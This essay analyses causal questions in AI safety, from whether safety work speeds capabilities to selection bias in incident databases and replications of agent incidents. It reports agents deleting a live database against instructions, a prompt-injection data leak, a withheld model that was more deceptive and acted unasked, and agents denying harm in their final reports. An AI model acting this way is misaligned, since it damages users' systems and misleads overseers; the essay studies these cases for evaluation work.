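*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. For example, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, and greater accuracy makes it more capable. Improving capability can also advance safety goals. Training on large general datasets, for instance, makes models both more accurate and more robust.

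They claim only that capability can increase or reduce harm, not that it is bad. They therefore recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They want researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability or, to be especially cautious, to leave capability unchanged. Their example is anomaly detection, noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate models are generally better at it, but researchers have also found ways to improve it without raising accuracy.

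This test would detect an effect that works through capability but not one that works through use. A method that made a model more dependable without raising its ImageNet score would pass, even though the model might then attract many more customers. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and so lead to earlier deployment. They reply that many companies have no credible safety efforts, but that the field should guard against this risk in future.

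The ratio of safety to capability is also a poor way to choose between projects. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued in an online discussion that a project adding one unit of safety and no capability is worth less than a project adding ten units of safety and one of capability, though the first has the better ratio. He would instead subtract the harm from faster progress from the good done by the added safety. If a unit of capability does X times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the second project is better whenever X is below 9, because its net benefit is 10 − X and the first project's is 1.

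### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known dispute over a capabilities externality concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind they rate highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it was a necessary first step towards harder alignment techniques. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

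*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends this research, arguing that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. Christiano also thought that holding back would have gained little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more hastily. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

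One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, had shown only a modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, anybody could easily use it, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. In his view, people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

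This disagreement is partly about what to compare ChatGPT with. The critic compares it with GPT-3 as it was, while Christiano compares it with a chatbot trained on good example dialogues. The modest difference between the two OpenAI models is good evidence that RLHF wasn't technically essential. It doesn't show that anyone would have released the other chatbot at the same time, and we can't test whether they would have.

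### Risk compensation

People may respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. In 1975 Sam Peltzman reported that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later accounts differ on how much of the benefit this cancelled. The economist Philip Trammell writes in *Notes on risk compensation* that drivers largely compensated, while *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the offset as partial. *Alignment Backfire* also cites a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play, and describes Gerald Wilde's stronger theory of risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to its previous level.

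The evidence for risk compensation is mixed. Trammell reports that the effect seems especially strong in NASCAR racing, but that many studies in other areas, including follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or none. He doesn't think this disproves the idea, because drivers would obviously be more careful if steering wheels had spikes pointing at their chests. Drivers may also take years to notice that their cars are safer, so a study that ended too early would miss the effect. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since one can always say that a study was too short.

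Trammell's model shows how the effect could be larger than the original benefit. A single AI lab chooses a level of capability C after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as C rises and rises with S. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI to be than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

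e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = S − k, and the probability of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). If S is less than k, the lab builds nothing and everyone survives. With k set to 1 for illustration, the results are:

| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
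| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

The direct effect of doubling safety work from 2 to 4, with capability held at 1, is to raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. The total effect, which includes the change in capability, is to lower it from 61% to 47%. If k were 0, the chance of survival would be 37% regardless of the amount of safety work. If the lab thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe, more safety work would raise the chance of survival.

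The results depend heavily on the assumption that more capability always brings more benefit, as the last column shows. With a limit on C, safety work first makes things worse and then better. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be few crashes. Once people were flying, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, and passengers had little to gain from recklessness.

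A commenter objected that risk compensation requires restraint. If AI developers are already going as fast as they can, the commenter argued, making their models safer can't make them go faster, so safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint at the time but expected this to change. OpenAI's pause in its work on Astra and its limits on who may use the model suggest that the change has begun. Safeguards that let OpenAI lift such limits would follow the path in Trammell's model from greater safety to greater risk-taking, although they might still reduce harm overall.

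A safety measure reduces harm directly only if it makes a system safer, but people compensate by taking more risks when they believe the system is safer, whether or not it is. The worst safeguards are therefore those that convince people a system is safe but do little to make it safer. For the same reason, tests that show a model is more dangerous than its developer thought can reduce harm without making the model safer. Trammell also recommends working on the safety of systems that developers would have released anyway, because this gives them less encouragement to release something stronger.

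### Races

Competition can make risk compensation worse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt all the firms equally. Each firm has a reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

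*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens in such a race when the technology becomes safer. Two states choose whether to wait, to use a weaker version that they understand well, or to use a stronger and riskier one. Safer technology lowers the risk directly (the direct effect) but also tempts states to use the stronger version (the compensation effect).

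An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the stronger one 40%, and a state that is only mildly hostile to its rival uses the weaker one. Safety research then cuts the stronger version's risk to 20%. The state now thinks that version is worth using, so the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. Everyone is better off than at the start only if research gets the stronger version's risk below 5%. A state that hated its rival would have used the stronger version all along, so the same research would have cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%. This is why Stafford and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that safety research is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies, even though enmity itself never makes disaster less likely.

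The model also predicts that a state slightly behind its rival may take the most risks, because cutting corners gives it a chance to win. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind drove human players to unsafe choices, which fits this prediction. Unsafe moves brought players higher immediate payoffs and faster progress, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when a disaster would also hurt everyone else.

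Safety rules can change developers' incentives, depending on whom the rules bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that chooses the safety and performance of a general-purpose AI system after learning the rule, and specialists who then adapt the system for particular uses. In this model, a weak standard that binds only the specialists can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both raise safety and performance above their levels without a rule. An analyst who looked only at the specialists' compliance would miss the developer's response.

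*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much coordination would reduce the probability of catastrophe, and finds that a common rule lowers it from 75% with racing to 5.8%. But the 75% comes from an outside forecast of the danger at full speed. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The model shows how much a common rule would help if a given forecast were right, but provides no independent evidence for the forecast.

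All these models assume that decision-makers carefully weigh safety against performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety they gain for what they give up. A developer that adopts whatever measures its staff or customers demand might not respond to safer technology as the models predict.

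### The "climb to Armageddon" argument

In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go further and argue that some safety measures are dangerous because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

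The version of the argument for AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
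4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. As a causal diagram, the argument is a chain:

safety measure → power of AI at first failure → harm

Under the premises called "comparison" and "getting worse", both arrows are positive. The chain omits any path by which the measure prevents failure altogether or limits the damage from a failure of a given size, and it omits everything that happens after the first failure. Most of the replies propose adding one of these to the chain.

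Optimists about preventing failure altogether reject the certain failure premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can realistically be. They add that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas destruction doesn't, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety.

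Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of failure is 10% this year and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is less than 20%. If the risk can never fall below 1% a year, the chance of failure within a century is at least 63%, and eventual failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect such a minimum, but they don't estimate how high it is, and a low enough minimum might make no difference for thousands of years.

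Even if the premise is rejected, some safety measures may not reduce expected deaths. Suppose that without a measure, AI is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, AI might never fail, but if it did, it would kill a million. The measure then reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of failure below 1%. In general, that chance has to be lower than the smaller death toll divided by the larger one. If AI is already powerful enough that its first failure would kill everyone, the ratio is 1, and any reduction in the chance of failure helps. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point for the climber, whose fall can't get worse once she is high enough for it to be fatal.

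Mitigation would limit the damage a failure does, as a safety net would make a climber's fall less harmful from any height. This would add a direct arrow from the measure to harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation also changes when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average is still year 10, but the average damage rises to (25 + 225) / 2 = 125. The arithmetic is correct, but they give no evidence that mitigation spreads failures out in this way, and a net that cut all damage by a quarter would more than offset the increase. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell.

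The argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They respond that losing the village might prompt people to protect the town. Failing to save the village would save lives overall if it cut the chance of the two later attacks by more than 2,000 / 430,000, or about 0.5%.

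So it matters a great deal whether small disasters lead people to prevent large ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world respond sensibly, and cites the response to COVID as a reason for doubt. Sterri and Skjelbred find substantial problems with a proposal to use AI accidents as warning shots to secure a lasting ban on advanced AI. If an early failure changes nothing, leaving out the safety measure just adds a smaller disaster to the larger one. But even a weak response could be enough to meet the 0.5% threshold, which is low.

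In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that it ignores pausing AI development, which some of the people most worried about AI want. A pause makes AI less powerful at any given date, so the comparison premise may well be false for it. Another reader pointed out that developers are rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If they would build the same systems regardless, a safety measure doesn't help them make AI more powerful, although it might still delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. The argument is strongest against measures that make further development possible without making eventual failure much less likely, and it doesn't extend to safety measures in general.

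### Could safety work be net negative?

Some people who have devoted their careers to AI safety take this possibility seriously. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that for the kind of large-scale impact that draws people to AI work, the odds of doing more good than harm are barely above even, "worse than 51/49". He still considers AI safety a great cause and expects his work to have a high impact.

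The odds that a safety project helps don't show how much it would help or harm. If a project has a 51% chance of preventing 100 deaths and a 49% chance of causing 50, it saves 26.5 lives in expectation. If it would instead prevent 50 deaths or cause 100, the same odds give 23.5 additional deaths in expectation. Someone who is unsure whether safety work helps therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the size of the effect along each causal path.

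Besides capability, people worry about how safety measures affect competition between developers. If the measures are voluntary and expensive, cautious developers may adopt them and slow down while reckless ones take the lead. The industry as a whole might then be no safer, even though each developer that adopted the measures would be. Enforcing the same measures on everyone would remove much of this effect, so the worry is more about a lack of regulation than about the research itself.

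Christiano complained that people who worry about safety research advancing AI capabilities rarely offer even rough estimates of the effect. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He expected even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities to add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power.

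If dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away, a 1% acceleration would bring it forward by about five weeks. Having a tenth of the field work on safety for a decade would then be worthwhile if it did more good than those five weeks would have. That seems likely, but the 1% estimate is an informal guess by someone whose own work is in question, and it covers only technical progress. It doesn't count the customers and investors that a safer product attracts, a path his critic thought was worth $10 billion.

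## Which incidents and which models are seen

In the worked examples so far, the analyst could see every deployment and every case of harm. Real incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and lists of AI models mostly contain what developers chose to release. In a causal diagram, whether a case gets into the data is its own variable, and studying only the cases that got in holds that variable fixed. If the variable is a collider, like the flag on conversations sent for human review, holding it fixed can create a misleading association.

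Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 incidents happen in a year, half at one famous company and half at obscure ones, and that 20% are severe in both groups. Newspapers report every severe incident, but only half of the mild ones at the famous company and a tenth of the mild ones elsewhere, so both severity and fame affect what is reported (severity → report ← fame). That makes 300 reports about the famous company and 140 about the others, with 100 severe incidents in each group. Severe incidents are therefore 33% of the famous company's reported incidents and 71% of the others'. Although the true rate is the same in both groups, a reader might conclude that the famous company is better at preventing serious harm.

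### What goes into an incident count

The number of reported incidents is the amount of use, times the harm per use, times the chance that somebody reports a case. Here is an invented example in which all three change:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harm per million uses | 2 | 1 |
| Total cases of harm | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that somebody reports a case | 5% | 20% |
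| Reported incidents | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadruple even though total harm stays the same and each use becomes half as dangerous. Dividing the reports by the amount of use doesn't help much, because the rate still rises from 0.1 to 0.2 reports per million uses when it should fall.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with raw incident counts. People define incidents differently, a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one, missing data looks like an absence of harm, and the totals depend on reporting habits. Reporting laws don't solve these problems yet, because the California and New York laws cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires the reports to be public.

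Their method starts with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Comparing how fast harm and exposure have grown gives one of four trajectories:

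| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

Mengesha and colleagues compare trends because a constant bias cancels out. If journalists report 5% of cases in both years, both counts are far too low, but their ratio is right. But in the invented example, reporting rose from 5% to 20%, so an analyst who measured harm by the reports would classify a mitigating trajectory as escalating. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues use news-based databases only to set a minimum for the harm.

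### Chatbots and self-harm

They tried the method on conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and 2025. They therefore count a bad answer as harm, whether or not it leads to an injury.

The databases were of little use for measuring this. A search of the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two general reports, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD's incident monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports.

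So they combined partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to the estimated number of Americans who used any chatbot in a given week, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's figures for its own models, which they read as roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

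| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with bad answers | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with bad answers | 60% | 33% |

Bad answers increased by two thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as mitigating. To allow for uncertainty, they assumed each harm figure was probably right to within a factor of 2 and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. A simulation then gave mitigating a weight of 58.6%, escalating 9.8% and unclassifiable 31.6%.

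The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad answers by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's share of bad answers. Dividing by the number of conversations therefore gives OpenAI's share again, averaged over the year. The 0.15% cancels out, and the user numbers only determine how much weight each month gets. If OpenAI's figures don't hold for real conversations, or for other companies' chatbots, better data on use won't make the conclusion reliable. The 60% is also probably too high as an average, because OpenAI measured it on conversations it described as challenging.

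The simulation doesn't capture this problem well because it draws harm and exposure independently. An error in the number of users would affect both and mostly cancel out, while an error in OpenAI's shares would not.

An average dominated by ChatGPT can also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Teenagers like platforms such as Character.AI, which have far fewer users than ChatGPT and let people talk to invented personas designed to agree with them.

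### Does a falling rate mean that safeguards work?

Mengesha and colleagues write that a mitigating trajectory suggests existing safeguards are working, but the safeguard is only one of several variables with an arrow into harm per use.

The harm rate also depends on who the users are. In an invented example, vulnerable people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, and everyone else uses it another 10 million times. Harm occurs 10 times per million uses among the vulnerable and once per million among the rest, which makes 110 cases, or 5.5 per million. The next year, use by everyone else grows to 50 million and each group's rate stays the same, so there are 150 cases, or 2.5 per million. The overall rate has more than halved, although no safeguard was added and vulnerable people are no safer.

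A change of users probably can't explain the trend in the self-harm case, because the rate comes from comparing models on difficult conversations. Greater capability might explain it, however. The share of bad answers fell from 60% to 20% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and the two models differ in general ability as well as in safety training. It fell again, from 20% to 8%, after an update to GPT-5 that OpenAI described in an account of its suicide prevention work. Although this second drop is smaller in percentage points, it is better evidence for safeguards, because the model's general ability presumably changed less.

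Developers tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better anyway, so a safeguard can seem more effective than it is. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect changes within a period, so a sharp rise followed by a fall looks like steady change.

There may be no usable rate for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and few people report failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found both unclassifiable. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by counting everyone who might be a target instead of the people criminals actually targeted. This gap is important because cyberattacks are among the harms for which developers have introduced their strictest safeguards.

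### How an incident comes to light

Incidents involving AI agents become public by very different routes. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) treat the route as one of the main things to record about an incident. They searched 17 kinds of source, from court records to security advisories, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. They also recorded whether anybody was harmed. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

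In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the harmful or risky action itself. Real harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24%, and it was much more common for agents that acted with more independence:

| How the incident came to light | Assistant | Agent needing approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
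| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness disclosed to the developer | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve real harm, and they make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. This difference could help explain why the bottom row seems to show that autonomy is dangerous. The overall 24% depends just as much on who publishes. It would be 31% without the largest source, an independent security research site, and 40% without the ten largest.

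Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. From the least autonomous systems to the most, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The same adjustment to the 336 records in the table gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Most of the pattern disappears, although some cells contain only one record.

This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. The diagram is more like autonomy → harm → disclosure route ← researchers' interests, because real harm is often why an event counts as an attack or a failure instead of a demonstration. Disclosure route is then an effect of the outcome, and adjusting for it can hide a real effect of autonomy. If harm alone determined the route, the adjusted shares would be identical however dangerous autonomy was. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the exercise as a check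 on how they collected the records, not as a causal adjustment. Estimating the effect of autonomy would require knowing how often each kind of agent ran, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The records are even less informative about safety measures. In 390 of the 487, the sources don't report how any safeguard performed. Safeguards that work rarely lead to a report, so someone relying on the registry could easily conclude that safeguards nearly always fail.

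The registry is better for finding kinds of failure that nobody is testing for. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, the benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, involve an attacker. The full registry includes 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A biased sample matters less for this purpose because a single well-documented case can show that a kind of failure happens, and researchers can then try to reproduce it in an experiment. However, Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they coded them.

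### Models that developers withhold

Developers decide which models to release before there are any incidents to report. Suppose developers have trained 100 models. Half are highly capable, half are safe, and the two properties are independent, so each combination of the two describes 25 models. Developers withhold the 25 that are neither highly capable nor safe, because nobody would want them. Of the 75 they release, 50 are highly capable, and half of those are safe. The other 25 are less capable, and all of them are safe.

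If high is 1 and low is 0, two thirds of the released models score 1 on capability, two thirds score 1 on safety and one third score 1 on both. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3 = −1/9. Each variable has a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. The negative correlation doesn't depend on having only two levels. If capability and safety are independent, normally distributed scores with equal variance, and developers release every model whose total is above average, the correlation among the released models is −0.47.

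A different release rule can produce the opposite result:

| Which models developers withhold | Capable models released that are safe | Less capable models released that are safe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Those neither capable nor safe | 50% | 100% | −0.5 |
| Those capable but unsafe | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to the last row. In September 2026 the company decided not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and for telling the user what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks and writing. But compared with its predecessor, it was more deceptive and would push ahead without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new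 AI model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Among the models OpenAI trains, the more persistent ones may well show less restraint. If the company withholds the models where this trade-off went badly, outsiders who test only the released ones might not see it. In November OpenAI released a later version that it called its most capable for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anyone comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra would miss the version in between, in which capability rose and reliability fell.

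This selection matters little to customers, who can only choose among released models. But a researcher who wants to know whether making models more capable makes them less safe would also need test results for the withheld models, which only the developers have.

Withheld models can still cause harm. Mint reported that many of the publicly known agent incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that the company never meant to release. Such an incident can appear in a database even though the model is on no public list and nobody outside the company knows how much staff used it. If an analyst divides all of a company's incidents by its customers' use, the rate for released models will wrongly include incidents caused by internal ones.

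### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

The most extreme selection would come from a catastrophe that killed everybody who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

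PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would still be inhabited, as would all 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly kill everyone. They suggest that the lack of very large recent impact craters on Earth may be an example of this effect.

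Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. As an invented example of how the two effects combine, suppose a planet is either dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, or quiet, with a 10% chance, and humanity survives each eruption with probability 0.1. People on a quiet planet are about 150 times as likely to survive ten periods as people on a dangerous one. The survivors then discover that one eruption occurred in those ten periods. Given that they survived, this is evidence that the planet is dangerous, and it reduces the ratio from 150 to 40. They would get the same ratio if eruptions never killed anyone and they counted one eruption in ten periods.

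The two effects always cancel in this way. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

where P is now the chance of an eruption in each period. The last factor doesn't contain P, so it makes no difference to which values of P fit the record best. In the language of diagrams, danger → eruptions → survival is a chain, and holding the number of eruptions fixed closes it. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same form. With newspaper reports of AI incidents, the path stays open because the analyst doesn't know how many cases of harm there were.

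Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that we differ from an ordinary observer because we could never have found a fatal eruption in our past. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies Earth from safety. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, but she has the same evidence about the volcano as her human contemporary. Thomas therefore thinks they should reach the same estimate.

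The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Somebody picks a gun at random, plays Russian roulette and survives. Their survival is evidence that they picked the safer gun, which gives them a reason to keep it for another round. A player who plans from the start to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch.

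The essay makes the shadow work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, a choice it rejects as arbitrary. One reader defended the shadow in a comment but later withdrew the defence. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors still accept the shadow, though they think that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years.

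Thomas has the better argument, at least for a danger that stays constant. He holds that humanity's survival is some evidence that the risk from AI has been low so far. The evidence is weak because the record is short. Even with a 10% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 66% chance of surviving the first four years.

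## Experiments and cohort studies on AI agents

Incident records rarely explain why one AI agent came across a hazard and another didn't. A company that lets an agent work on its live database may also keep poor backups and supervise the agent badly. Its agents would then do more damage even if the database arrangement made no difference:

hazard ← carelessness → harm

Deciding by coin toss which agents get the live database removes every arrow into the hazard, including those from carelessness, capability and common causes that nobody has thought of. Adjustment can't do this because it only deals with measured confounders.

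Medical researchers randomise because patients differ and nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers can run an AI agent twice with the same model, files and instructions, once with the hazard and once without it. Capability is then identical in both conditions, whereas randomisation would only make it similar on average. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same start can still end differently, and researchers have to compare rates of harm over many runs.

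### Rebuilding reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to test the causes people name when they report an incident. Its system, ROGUE-AI, consists mostly of AI agents that find reports, check them against better sources and build offline copies of what happened. It collected 253 incidents, of which 199 were verified cases where an action the agent chose had caused the harm. From these it built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

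One replicated incident is the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent. The report traced the deletion to development work sharing a database with the live site. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug during a freeze on changes, and running the usual tests wipes 1,206 live records. The matched control is the same except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

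For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, the effect is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where ¬H means that the hazard is absent. The difference between the two harm rates estimates this effect without bias if three conditions hold:

- some way of behaving causes the harm when the hazard is present;
- no way of behaving causes it when the hazard is absent;
- the two versions differ only in the hazard.

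Wang and colleagues add two conditions for applying the result to the original incident. An agent doing the task normally must come across the hazard, and the copy must not add any rule, pressure or hint that the report lacks. Before the real runs, a deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the incident version but not in the control. Ordinary code checks files, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would be unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful runs.

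Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. For GPT-5.6-luna, the counts were 64 of 357 and 1 of 549. The near-zero rate in the controls is expected, because the second condition requires a control in which the harm can't happen. For example, tests that use a temporary database can't wipe the live one. The 18% to 33% rate is more informative because it shows how often current models cause avoidable harm when the hazard is present.

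Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, but they count a replication as a success if any model caused harm in even one run. In the main runs, hazard and control differed significantly in only 32 of the 108 replications. Another 23 showed some harm, 51 showed none and 2 had no control. Older or weaker models later reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51, and further rounds produced it in 16 more, often after a change such as extra turns or a missing detail of the product. The comparison stayed fair because the controls got the same changes, but 89% isn't the chance that a current agent will repeat a reported mistake.

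The results for single incidents are also less reliable than the averages. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, harm occurred in 11 of 30 runs, close to the original 11 of 33. But the two versions agreed on whether the harm repeated for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Seven of the 108 replications had no control that passed the check for differing only in the hazard.

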